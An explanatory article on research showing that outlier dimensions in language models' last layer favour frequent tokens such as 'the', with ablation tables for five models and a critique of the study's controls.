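# How outlier dimensions in the last layer of language models favour frequent tokens

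## What an outlier dimension is and how a model scores the next token

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Inside the model, a long list of numbers represents the text so far, and each place in that list is a dimension. Most of the numbers are small and change with the text, but in many models a few dimensions, called outlier dimensions, hold very large positive or negative values on most inputs. Engineers first encountered these extreme values as a problem for quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Removing a handful of outlier dimensions can also damage a model far more than their number would suggest.

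Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for an answer in the last layer, whose output the model uses to make its prediction. They examined eight openly available models and concluded that in five of them the outlier dimensions raise the scores of common tokens such as "the". The study first appeared as a preprint in March 2025. The peer-reviewed version, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025), followed in November.

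### From a context to a predicted token

All eight models are decoder-only transformers, which means that they process text from left to right and that each position has access only to itself and to what came before. The model first turns every token of the context into a vector, a list of between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers depending on the model. The vectors then pass through a stack of 32 to 48 layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what was already there:

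$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the set of vectors after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the layer's computation. In $F_\ell$, attention mixes in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network (usually called an MLP) transforms each position separately. The model predicts the next token from only the vector at the last position, because only that vector can contain information from the whole context.

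Before the model uses this vector for prediction, it rescales it. Five of the eight models (Llama, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen) do so with RMSNorm, and Pythia, OPT and StableLM use the older LayerNorm. For a vector $x$ with $d$ dimensions, the two formulas are

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

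where $\mu$ is the mean of the $d$ numbers, $\sigma^2$ is their variance, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The sign $\odot$ stands for multiplication dimension by dimension. The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ hold one learned number per dimension, fixed once training ends. LayerNorm thus moves the numbers so that their mean is zero, divides them all by their spread, stretches or shrinks each dimension by its own weight and finally adds a constant to each. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the first step was dispensable and left it out. In their experiments the simpler version performed about as well and cut running time by 7% to 64%. If the numbers in $x$ already average zero, the central steps of the two methods give the same result, as *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) points out, and the only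 difference left is the constant $\beta$.

The output of this final normalisation is the vector of last-layer activations, $c$. The model compares it with the unembedding matrix, a large table with one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per dimension. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,768 tokens and Gemma's about 256,000. The score of a token $t$, its logit, is the dot product of $c$ with that token's row $u_t$:

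$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i\, u_{ti}$$

According to *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, this is the only place where such a model compares representations on a large scale. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\text{logit}_s}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the token with the highest logit is also the most probable one, and finding the model's top prediction requires only the logits.

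Suppose a model has three dimensions and a vocabulary of two tokens, "the" and "river". In some context the activations are 0.5, −1 and 10, so the third dimension is the extreme one. The row for "the" is (0.2, 0.1, 0.3) and the row for "river" is (2, −2, 0.05). The logit of "the" is then 0.1 − 0.1 + 3 = 3.0, and that of "river" is 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5. Softmax gives "river" a probability of about 62%. Nearly all of the score for "the" comes from the third dimension. If that dimension held a value near 10 in every context, it would always add about three points to the logit of "the".

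The same arithmetic shows that a large activation can have little effect. If the third column held the same number for both tokens, the outlier dimension would add the same amount to both logits, and softmax would give the same probabilities as without it. An outlier dimension can therefore influence predictions only to the extent that its column in the unembedding matrix varies across tokens. Several outlier dimensions can also cancel one another when their contributions to a logit are added.

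### Why guessing common words pays

In any natural text, a few words appear constantly and most appear rarely. Macocco and colleagues took 50,000 non-overlapping passages of 101 words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each passage started at the beginning of a sentence and stayed within one article. The models received the first 100 words as context, and the correct answer was the first token of the 101st. Because that word could fall anywhere in a sentence, it could be any part of speech. Even so, "the" and "a" together made up 7.5% of the correct answers, or about 3,750.

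A random guess among Pythia's 50,688 tokens would be right about once in 50,000 tries. A program that ignored the context and always answered with the more common of "the" and "a" would be right at least 3.75% of the time, because that word must account for at least half of their combined 7.5%. That is about two thousand times better than chance, but far below the 43% to 52% that a trained model gets right on this test.

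Training also encourages a model to favour frequent tokens. The penalty for each prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. When the context offers few clues, a model keeps its average penalty low by giving tokens probability in proportion to how often they occur, so most of the probability goes to a small number of very common tokens. A fixed preference for frequent tokens is therefore useful, provided other parts of the computation can override it when the context is informative. This reasoning doesn't show where in the network such a preference would sit.

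### How the outlier dimensions are picked out

To identify outlier dimensions, Macocco and colleagues ran each model on all 50,000 contexts and recorded the last-layer activations at each context's final token. For a model with 5,120 dimensions, this yields 5,120 × 50,000 = 256 million values. They ranked these by absolute value and marked the top 1%, here 2.56 million values, as extreme. They then took each dimension's median activation over the 50,000 contexts and counted the dimension as an outlier if that median fell within the extreme range. An outlier dimension therefore has an extreme value on at least half of the inputs.

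The rule puts a ceiling on how many dimensions can qualify. With $d$ dimensions and $N$ contexts, the extreme band has room for $0.01 \times d \times N$ numbers. Each outlier dimension takes up at least $N/2$ of those places. If $k$ is the number of outlier dimensions, then

$$k \cdot \frac{N}{2} \le 0.01\, d N \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \le 0.02\, d$$

At most 2% of the dimensions can pass, or 102 of 5,120. A model could reach that number only if each outlier dimension were extreme in almost exactly half of the contexts and no other dimension ever entered the band. If the outlier dimensions were extreme in every context, at most 1% could pass, or 51.

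The rule limits how many dimensions can qualify as outliers, but it doesn't guarantee that any will. The top 1% of values could be scattered over thousands of dimensions, each extreme only occasionally, and then no dimension's median would fall in the top 1%. The existence of outlier dimensions is therefore a finding about the models, although their small number is partly a result of the rule.

The preprint reports the following counts. The ceilings come from the derivation above, and the z-score is how many standard deviations the outlier dimensions lie above the average absolute activation in the last layer.

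| Model | Final normalisation | Dimensions | Ceiling | Outlier dimensions | Mean z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | LayerNorm | 5,120 | 102 | 36 | 9.8 |
| Mistral-7B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 81 | 28 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 81 | 12 | 11.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | RMSNorm | 5,120 | 102 | 24 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | RMSNorm | 5,120 | 102 | 38 | 8.8 |
| OPT-13B | LayerNorm | 5,120 | 102 | 4 | 29.1 |
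| Gemma-2-9B | RMSNorm | 3,584 | 71 | 6 | 17.2 |
| StableLM-2-12B | LayerNorm | 5,120 | 102 | 23 | 9.2 |

(The text of the preprint gives 36 as the highest count, but its table lists 38 for Qwen.) No model's count comes near its ceiling, and outlier dimensions make up less than 1% of the layer in every model, but they account for many of its extreme values. Pythia's 36 outlier dimensions fill at least 900,000 of the 2.56 million places in the band, or about 35%, and would fill 70% if they were extreme in every context.

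The outlier dimensions have z-scores that average about nine or more, meaning they lie that many standard deviations above the mean. Ranking in the top 1% would not establish this, since the top 1% of a fairly even set of numbers would not be very large. Some outlier dimensions are far more extreme than others in the same model. Qwen's z-scores, for example, average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 7.1. OPT and Gemma have the fewest outlier dimensions and the most extreme ones.

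### Where in the network they appear

Macocco and colleagues applied the same rule to every layer. In six of the eight models, all but Gemma and OPT, the last layer has many more outlier dimensions than any earlier layer. Most of the outlier dimensions in Pythia's last layer are not outliers in earlier layers. In the other models too, the last-layer set tends to emerge only in late layers, though how late varies by model.

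Because the rule ranks values within one layer at a time, this pattern cannot come from activations growing larger with depth. The authors take it as a sign that these dimensions have a role specific to producing output. Their location fits that idea, but it is indirect evidence. The last-layer vector has been through the final normalisation, which has a separate weight for every dimension, and the earlier layers' outputs have not. Part of the jump at the end may therefore come from that step rather than from anything the last layer computes.

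### Massive activations are something else

Researchers use several overlapping names for extreme values, and "massive activations" is the one most easily confused with outlier dimensions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the source of the term, applies it to a single number in a hidden state if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in that hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, an older Meta model, the paper reports at most four such numbers among the roughly 40,000 in a hidden state. The largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2.

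These numbers occur in fixed dimensions, 1415 and 2533 in that model, but only at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token. In other models, including Mistral-7B, they also occur at further punctuation marks and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of". An outlier dimension, by contrast, has an extreme value at the end of most passages, whatever the last token is. One study found massive activations in Mistral-7B and the other found 28 last-layer outlier dimensions in it, so a model can evidently have both.

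They also differ in where they occur in the network. Massive activations in LLaMA2-7B appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant through the middle layers and shrink in the last few. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern using a threshold of 1,000 times the mean, and traced the decline to later layers adding values of the opposite sign. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the abrupt appearance to one fixed channel in the input of a particular feed-forward network. Once the value in that channel passes a certain point, the feed-forward network's output contains massive activations.

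Massive activations affect the model through attention. At each position, attention distributes a fixed total weight over the available tokens, and tokens with massive activations attract most of it, a pattern called an attention sink. An and colleagues found that over 95% of the tokens with extreme activations also had extreme attention. The vectors that attention copies from these tokens are unusually small, so a position that attends mostly to a sink takes in little new information. Sun and colleagues interpret massive activations as fixed biases that the model stores at dispensable tokens. An and colleagues argue instead that they regulate how strongly attention updates a position, depending on the context. Under either interpretation, massive activations influence the next token indirectly, whereas a last-layer outlier dimension contributes directly to the logit sum.

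Macocco and colleagues checked for an overlap by applying An and colleagues' threshold to the last layer of their own models, and found no massive activations there. But their data contain only one vector per context, taken at the end of a 100-word passage, so the check could hardly have caught something confined to the opening token. Both other groups observed massive activations fading in the final layers, which is better evidence that the two phenomena are distinct.

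Massive activations and the outlier dimensions of the last layer are easy to confuse, partly because both involve frequent tokens. Massive activations tend to occur where a full stop or a word like "of" appears in the input, while the outlier dimensions favour such tokens as output.

Two other terms are closer in meaning to outlier dimensions. "Outlier features" are dimensions with large values at many tokens and in many layers. Sun and colleagues counted 10 of them in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none coincided with a dimension that held massive activations. In *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu uses "residual sinks" for a few fixed dimensions with persistently large values. These resemble outlier dimensions in their constancy, but Qiu attributes a different function to them.

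### Testing a dimension by setting it to zero

To find out what the outlier dimensions do, Macocco and colleagues used zero-ablation, which means they set chosen entries of the last-layer vector to 0 and had the model compute its logits from the altered vector. In the toy model above, zeroing the third dimension lowers the logit of "the" from 3.0 to 0 and that of "river" from 3.5 to 3.0, so the probability of "river" rises from 62% to 95%. The researchers ran the test once with the outlier dimensions zeroed and once with all the other dimensions zeroed. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of randomly drawn dimensions, repeating the draw ten times.

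At this point in the network, the effect of an ablation is easy to interpret because no later layer processes the change. Each logit changes by exactly the terms removed from its sum. The effect of an ablation in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so the final damage may have little to do with what the altered numbers originally contributed.

Zero is still an odd value to choose for a dimension that is rarely near zero. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at layer 2, the model's average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the same activations to their average values, accuracy was 68.94%. The model's accuracy depended on these activations being large, but not on their small variations. Zero-ablation alone could not have shown which mattered, because it removes both the constant part of a value and the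 part that varies. This is less of a drawback for the last layer, where the hypothesis concerns the constant part, a standing bonus for common tokens.

The random comparison is also limited because it matches the outlier dimensions in number but not in size, and removing 36 small terms from a sum will usually change it less than removing 36 large ones. In most of the eight models, removing the outlier dimensions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, but we would expect roughly that from their size alone. Evidence for a link with common words has to come from which tokens the model predicts more often, and which less often, once the outlier dimensions are removed.

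## Removing the outlier dimensions from five models

Pythia-12B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B all made more mistakes and gave more varied answers when their outlier dimensions were removed. Macocco and colleagues counted how often each model's top-scoring token was the correct answer over the 50,000 Wikipedia passages, first with the intact last-layer vector and then with either the outlier dimensions or all the others set to zero. For further comparison, they kept only a random set of dimensions, equal in number to the outliers. All the figures come from the preprint. The peer-reviewed version has an identical abstract, so its conclusions are the same.

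| Accuracy | Full model | Outlier dimensions removed | Only outlier dimensions kept | Only random dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | under 0.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | under 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | under 0.1% |

Pythia's 36 outlier dimensions make up 0.7% of its last-layer vector. Removing them lowered the model's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, or about 4,350 correct answers. Qwen's accuracy fell by 17.7 points, more than a third of its original accuracy, and Mistral's fell the least, by 4.7 points. When the researchers removed the same number of random dimensions instead, accuracy stayed the same to three significant digits.

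They also counted how many different tokens each model predicted over the 50,000 passages. A model that always predicted "the" would have a count of 1.

| Distinct tokens predicted | Full model | Outlier dimensions removed | Only outlier dimensions kept | Only random dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 | 7,254 |
| Mistral-7B | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 | 4,518 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 | 2,367 |
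| OLMo-2-13B | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 | 5,787 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 | 10,236 |

The last column gives the average over ten random draws. Removing the outlier dimensions raised the count by 60% in OLMo, by about half in Pythia and Llama, by 37% in Qwen and by 12% in Mistral. A standing bonus for common tokens would explain this. Without the bonus, the model would predict a rarer word in passages where "the" had narrowly outscored it, and that word differs from one passage to the next.

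But the bonus would have to cover more than one or two words. "The" and "a" together made up 7.5% of the correct answers, so a model that got all of them right before the ablation and all of them wrong after it would have lost only 7.5 points of accuracy. Pythia, OLMo and Qwen all lost more than that, so they must have lost other correct answers too. Commas and words such as "of" and "and" could account for some of these. Macocco and colleagues did not break the lost answers down by token, so it is unclear how much of Qwen's large loss involved common tokens.

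### How probable the correct token remains

Accuracy changes only when the model's top-ranked token changes. To catch smaller shifts, Macocco and colleagues also measured surprisal, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. Training penalises the same quantity. A surprisal of 0 means the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and each additional point divides that probability by about 2.7. The table gives the median over all passages, with the first and third quartiles in brackets. For the random dimensions, the three values were identical within the reported precision.

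| Surprisal | Full model | Outlier dimensions removed | Only outlier dimensions kept | Only random dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 1.9 (0.6–4.0) | 2.8 (1.0–4.9) | 9.0 (8.0–9.8) | 10.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.6 (0.5–3.5) | 1.9 (0.6–4.0) | 8.9 (8.2–9.6) | 10.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.5 (0.4–3.4) | 2.1 (0.6–4.2) | 9.7 (8.5–10.7) | 11.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.2 (0.2–3.2) | 2.2 (0.6–4.6) | 7.8 (6.4–9.4) | 11.4 |
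| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4 (0.3–3.4) | 3.2 (0.7–7.0) | 10.6 (8.8–15.1) | 11.8 |

(The preprint's caption describes these as values for the predicted token, while its appendix text refers to the correct token. The text must be right. A model's top token always has a probability of at least one divided by the size of the vocabulary, which for Qwen means a surprisal of at most 11.9, and the table contains a 15.1.)

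The median probability of the correct token fell from about 15% to 6% in Pythia, from 20% to 15% in Mistral, and from 25% to 4% in Qwen. Qwen's third-quartile surprisal rose from 3.4 to 7.0 nats, so in a quarter of the passages the ablated model gave the correct token a probability of less than one in a thousand. No other model in the group deteriorated that much on its harder passages.

With only a few random dimensions left, all the logits are close to zero and softmax spreads the probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. For Pythia's 50,688 tokens, an even spread gives a surprisal of 10.8, close to the 10.7 in the table. The outlier dimensions alone did better than this at the median in all five models. They gave the correct token about five times as much probability as the random dimensions did in Pythia, and more than thirty times as much in OLMo. In Qwen the gain at the median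 was small, and in a quarter of the passages the correct token received less than a twentieth of the probability an even spread would have given it, which happens when the dimensions strongly favour a few tokens and the correct one is not among them.

### What the outlier dimensions predict alone

When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions, a few tokens made up a large share of the predictions. They listed every token that a model predicted more than 1,000 times in this condition, except those the full model never predicted. These are the outlier-favoured tokens. The last column gives their combined count as a share of the 50,000 passages.

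| Model | Outlier-favoured tokens, with number of predictions | Share of passages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | "the" 15,272; "a" 5,015; "D" 1,716 | 44% |
| Mistral-7B | "the" 1,665; "a" 1,619; a space 1,568; "un" 1,531; "two" 1,163; "large" 1,106 | 17% |
| Llama-3-8B | "in" about 15,200; comma 10,063; opening bracket 9,293; "and" 5,227; a space 1,930 | about 83% |
| OLMo-2-13B | "the" 21,532; a space 11,275; comma 3,515; "The" 3,181; "in" 1,241; "A" 1,018 | 84% |
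| Qwen2.5-14B | a space 11,967; "the" 5,982; comma 4,708 | 45% |

Most of these are among the most common tokens in English text. A bare space can also be common, because some tokenizers split off the space before a numeral, so it can be the first token of any number. The pattern is clearest in Llama and OLMo, which predicted just five or six tokens for five-sixths of the passages. It is weakest in Mistral, whose list includes "two" and "large". Mistral's most frequent prediction appeared for barely 3% of the passages. Mistral also lost the least accuracy when the researchers removed its outlier dimensions.

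Keeping only the outlier dimensions allows a fairer comparison with random dimensions than removing them does. Multiplying every activation in a vector by ten also multiplies every logit by ten, so the top token stays the same. The larger activations of the outlier dimensions therefore cannot explain why they predict different tokens from a random set. In Pythia, the 36 outlier dimensions produced 195 different tokens and were right about once in 21 passages, while 36 random dimensions produced more than 7,000 and were right about once in 10,000.

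The low number of distinct tokens is more or less expected, since an outlier dimension must by definition have an extreme value on at least half of the inputs. Dimensions with nearly the same values in every passage will put nearly the same tokens on top every time. However, the definition doesn't restrict which tokens these are. They could have been obscure fragments, but in Llama, OLMo and Pythia they are mostly words and punctuation marks that occur in almost every paragraph.

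The outlier dimensions are still poor predictors by themselves. Those of Mistral, Llama and Qwen were right only 1.2% to 1.7% of the time, while always predicting the more common of "the" and "a" would be right at least 3.75% of the time. This doesn't count against the hypothesis, because a bonus for common tokens only has to decide between candidates that the rest of the vector leaves with similar scores.

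The same results show that the outlier dimensions are not strictly constant. If they were, they would rank the same token first in all 50,000 passages, but even in Llama, where the list is shortest, 150 different tokens came first. Pythia's accuracy suggests that some of this variation follows the context. Suppose its outlier dimensions predicted tokens in the proportions listed above, but regardless of the passage. They predicted "the" in 30.5% of passages, and it was the correct answer in at most 7.5%, so predicting "the" would be right in at most 2.3% of all passages. The other tokens, each under 2% of predictions except "a" and "D", could together add at most about 1.9 points. Accuracy would then be at most about 4.2%. The actual accuracy was 4.7%. The gap is small, but over 50,000 passages it is several times larger than chance would produce.

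### Predictions and word frequency

A list of favoured tokens covers only the extreme cases. To test the link with frequency over the whole range of predicted tokens, Macocco and colleagues compared how often a model predicted each token with how often the token occurs in the full WikiText-103 corpus. They took logarithms of both numbers and fitted a straight line:

$$\log n_t = a + b \log f_t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n_t \propto f_t^{\,b}$$

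Here $n_t$ is the number of passages in which the model predicts token $t$, $f_t$ is the token's frequency in the corpus, and $b$ is the slope. With a slope of 1, a token that is ten times as common receives ten times as many predictions, and with a higher slope it receives more than that. The full Pythia model had a slope of 1.35, so a token that was ten times as common received about 22 times as many predictions. Without the outlier dimensions, the slope was 0.74 and the token received between 5 and 6 times as many.

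The researchers also calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the tokens. It equals 1 if the tokens the model predicts most often are also the most common, in exactly the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Model | Slope, full model | Slope, outlier dimensions removed | Fall in slope | Rank correlation, full model | Rank correlation, outlier dimensions removed | Fall in rank correlation |
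|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 1.35 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.23 | 1.06 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.26 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.24 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.22 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

Both measures fell in all five models. In four of them, the slope fell from above 1 to below 1, so these models went from over-predicting common tokens to under-predicting them. Mistral again changed the least, and its slope stayed slightly above 1.

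The test counts only the top prediction in each passage, which exaggerates the share of common tokens even if a model's probabilities are perfect. For example, if the right answer in 100 similar passages is "the" 30 times and a different rare word each of the other 70 times, a model with perfect probabilities gives "the" a 30% chance in every passage. No other word is nearly as likely, so "the" is its top prediction all 100 times. A slope above 1 therefore does not mean that the full models overestimate how likely common words are. Nor does a slope closer to 1 after the ablation mean that a model is better, and accuracy fell in all five cases.

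The models rank differently on different measures. Qwen lost far more accuracy than any other model, but its slope fell by only 0.27, compared with 0.61 in Pythia and 0.60 in OLMo. If outlier dimensions only favoured common tokens, we would expect the model that lost the most accuracy to show one of the largest changes in slope. Qwen's outlier dimensions may therefore do something else as well, although Qwen's rank correlation also fell the most.

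Even without the outlier dimensions, every model predicted common tokens more often than rare ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model that predicts correctly will often predict "the". But Macocco and colleagues also found that many of the remaining dimensions correlate strongly with word frequency, and they left the experiment of removing those dimensions, or keeping only those, to future work. Without that experiment, it is hard to say whether the outlier dimensions have a special role or are the largest members of a wider group.

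Each line can include only tokens that the model predicted at least once, because zero has no logarithm. In Pythia, that means about 7,500 tokens before the ablation and about 11,100 after it. Part of the change in slope could therefore come from the newly added tokens rather than from a change in how often the model predicts the old ones. Fitting both lines to the tokens predicted in both runs would settle this.

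### Damage or a specific effect

A less interesting explanation for the ablation results is that removing the outlier dimensions simply damages the prediction. Any large disturbance to the logits will replace some correct top-ranked tokens with a variety of others. This lowers accuracy, raises the number of distinct tokens predicted, and weakens the link between predictions and word frequency. The five models showed all three changes.

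Removing random dimensions was meant to rule this out, but their activations are too small for that. In Pythia, the outlier dimensions lie on average 9.8 standard deviations above the mean absolute activation. If ordinary activations roughly follow a bell curve around zero, such a value is nearly seven times as large as a typical one. By that estimate, the 36 outlier dimensions account for as much of the vector's squared length as 1,600 or more ordinary dimensions, but the control removed only 36.

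A control of matching size would remove far more dimensions, chosen at random, or subtract a random vector with the same length as the outlier dimensions' part of the original vector. If accuracy fell as before but the slope stayed near 1.35, the change in slope would be specific to the outlier dimensions. If the slope fell just as far, the frequency test would show little more than general damage to the model. Macocco and colleagues report no such control. StableLM, one of the three models outside this group, offers some indirect evidence. It lost 19.2 points of accuracy without its outlier dimensions but predicted far fewer distinct tokens, so heavy damage doesn't always make predictions more varied.

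Because of this gap, the experiment that kept only the outlier dimensions is better evidence for a link with common tokens. Size cannot affect which token ranks first in that experiment, and general damage would not explain why "the" and "in" are the tokens that remain. The evidence is strong in Llama, OLMo and Pythia, fairly good in Qwen and weak in Mistral.

Outlier dimensions may also do more than favour common tokens. *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties* (Zhao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a small subset of dimensions that become outliers during pretraining and encode critical knowledge. If this were also true of the last layer in these five models, removing the outlier dimensions would make the models get some answers wrong for reasons unrelated to word frequency.

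Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency*, linked outliers in BERT and RoBERTa to how often the input tokens occur in the training data. These two models fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. According to Macocco and colleagues, Puccetti and colleagues also observed, informally, that BERT tended to predict more frequent tokens after its outliers were removed, the opposite of what happened in the five models here. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the different architecture and definition of an outlier may explain the conflict. Puccetti and colleagues looked for unusually large weights that recur in the same dimension from layer to layer, so their ablation also disturbed the layers in between, whereas a change to the last-layer vector affects only the logits. The finding for the five models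 may therefore not apply to BERT-like models, or to outliers in earlier layers.

The choice of corpus matters less. Macocco and colleagues took their frequencies from WikiText-103 because the training data of most of the models are not public. "The" and the comma are near the top of any English frequency list, but a fragment of computer code may be common in the training data and almost absent from Wikipedia. Such errors mostly affect the lower part of the frequency range. They also affect the full and ablated models alike, so they are unlikely to have caused the fall in slope. WikiText is a reasonable standard for how often a token ought to appear as an answer, because the passages also came from it. It is a weaker basis for the claim that the models acquired the preference from the skewed frequencies of their training text. Researchers could repeat the test with the actual counts for Pythia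 and OLMo, whose training data are public.

The five models date from 2023 and 2024. In the most closely related work on outliers from 2026, Qiu argues that outliers act together with normalisation to rescale the other dimensions. Macocco and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero after the final normalisation, so the remaining dimensions kept the values they had in the intact model. The ablation therefore isolates what the outlier dimensions add to the logits, and its results neither support nor contradict a rescaling role.

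### The constant part and the varying part

What the outlier dimensions add to the logit of a token $t$ has a constant part, which comes from their average values, and a part that varies with the passage. Zero-ablation removes both. If $O$ is the set of outlier dimensions and $\bar c_i$ is the average activation of dimension $i$, then

$$\sum_{i \in O} c_i u_{ti} \;=\; \sum_{i \in O} \bar c_i u_{ti} \;+\; \sum_{i \in O} (c_i - \bar c_i)\, u_{ti}$$

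The first sum on the right is a fixed number for each token, so any constant bonus for common tokens would be in it. The second sum varies between passages, and mean-ablation, which replaces each activation with its average, removes only this sum. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Caples gives this as the reason to prefer mean-ablation when looking for the parts of a model that a task depends on. If a test consists entirely of Python code, a feature that detects Python is active in every example. Mean-ablation leaves that feature in place, so the analysis can focus on what differs between examples.

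Mean-ablation would also show how much the fixed bonus and the varying part each matter in the five models. If Pythia kept an accuracy near 43% and a slope near 1.35 after mean-ablation, the fixed bonus would account for nearly all the damage from zero-ablation. If accuracy fell towards 34%, the model would depend on the outlier dimensions mainly for information about the context. The reverse experiment, subtracting the averages and keeping the deviations, would test the fixed bonus directly. Pythia predicted 195 distinct tokens from the outlier dimensions alone, so the varying part is large enough to change the top prediction in that setting. This result doesn't establish how much the varying part matters when the other 5,084 dimensions are present.

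Macocco and colleagues did not run either experiment, but they did calculate how much the outlier dimensions add to the logits of particular tokens in each passage. If the amount added to a token's logit is constant, it should be about as large for "the" in passages where "the" is the wrong next token as in passages where it is the right one.

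## How 36 dimensions raise the score of "the" in Pythia-12B

A token's logit is a sum with one term per dimension, so the share that comes from the outlier dimensions is simply the sum of their terms. Let $D$ be the set of all last-layer dimensions, $O$ the set of outlier dimensions and $R$ the set of remaining dimensions. In Pythia-12B these sets have 5,120, 36 and 5,084 members. As before, $c_i$ is the activation of dimension $i$ in a particular passage. The number $u_{ti}$, the weight of token $t$ in dimension $i$, comes from the token's row in the unembedding matrix and never changes. Then

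$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_{i \in D} c_i u_{ti} = \sum_{i \in O} c_i u_{ti} + \sum_{i \in R} c_i u_{ti}$$

The two sums on the right are the logit contributions of the outlier dimensions and of the remaining dimensions. The split is exact because the model only multiplies and adds between the last-layer activations and the logits.

In an invented example, a model has one outlier dimension with an activation of 10 and two other dimensions with activations of 1 and 0.5. The row for "the" is (0.5, 1, 0) and the row for "States" is (0.1, 0, 3).

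| Token | Outlier contribution | Remaining contribution | Logit | Probability of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 | 6 | 0.97 |
| "States" | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |

Without the outlier dimension, the logits are 1 for "the" and 1.5 for "States", so "States" is more likely, with a probability of 0.62. The outlier dimension adds 4 points more to the logit of "the" than to that of "States". Its weights are modest, and "States" has a much larger weight in another dimension, but the activation of 10 multiplies the 0.4 difference between the two tokens' outlier weights.

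Softmax converts a difference between two logits into a ratio of probabilities. For any two tokens $t$ and $s$,

$$\frac{p_t}{p_s} = e^{\text{logit}_t - \text{logit}_s} = \exp\Big(\sum_{i \in O} c_i (u_{ti} - u_{si})\Big) \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{i \in R} c_i (u_{ti} - u_{si})\Big)$$

Each set of dimensions therefore multiplies the odds by its own factor. In the example, the outlier dimension multiplies the odds of "the" against "States" by about 55 and the other two dimensions multiply them by about 0.6, so the final odds are about 33 to 1.

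### Two correlations with word frequency

Outlier dimensions can favour common tokens in general only if common and rare tokens tend to have different weights in those dimensions. Macocco and colleagues looked for such a link with two tests, which both examine one dimension at a time using Spearman's rank correlation and token frequencies from WikiText-103.

The activation test correlates a dimension's activation in each of the 50,000 passages with the corpus frequency of the token the model predicted there. The correlation is strongly positive if the activation tends to be higher when the model predicts a common token, and strongly negative if it tends to be lower. The weight test uses the unembedding matrix instead of the passages. It correlates each token's weight in the dimension's column with that token's frequency, so a strong positive correlation means that common tokens tend to have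 higher weights.

In Pythia, most non-outlier dimensions had correlations near 0 on both tests. The outlier dimensions' correlations spread much more widely in both directions, and a sizeable share were strong. Chance can't explain this spread, because with about 50,000 pairs per dimension it would rarely produce a correlation beyond ±0.01. In the other seven models, outlier dimensions were also much more likely than others to correlate strongly with frequency. These include the three models in which removing the outlier dimensions has a different effect, so a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model's outlier dimensions raise the scores of common tokens.

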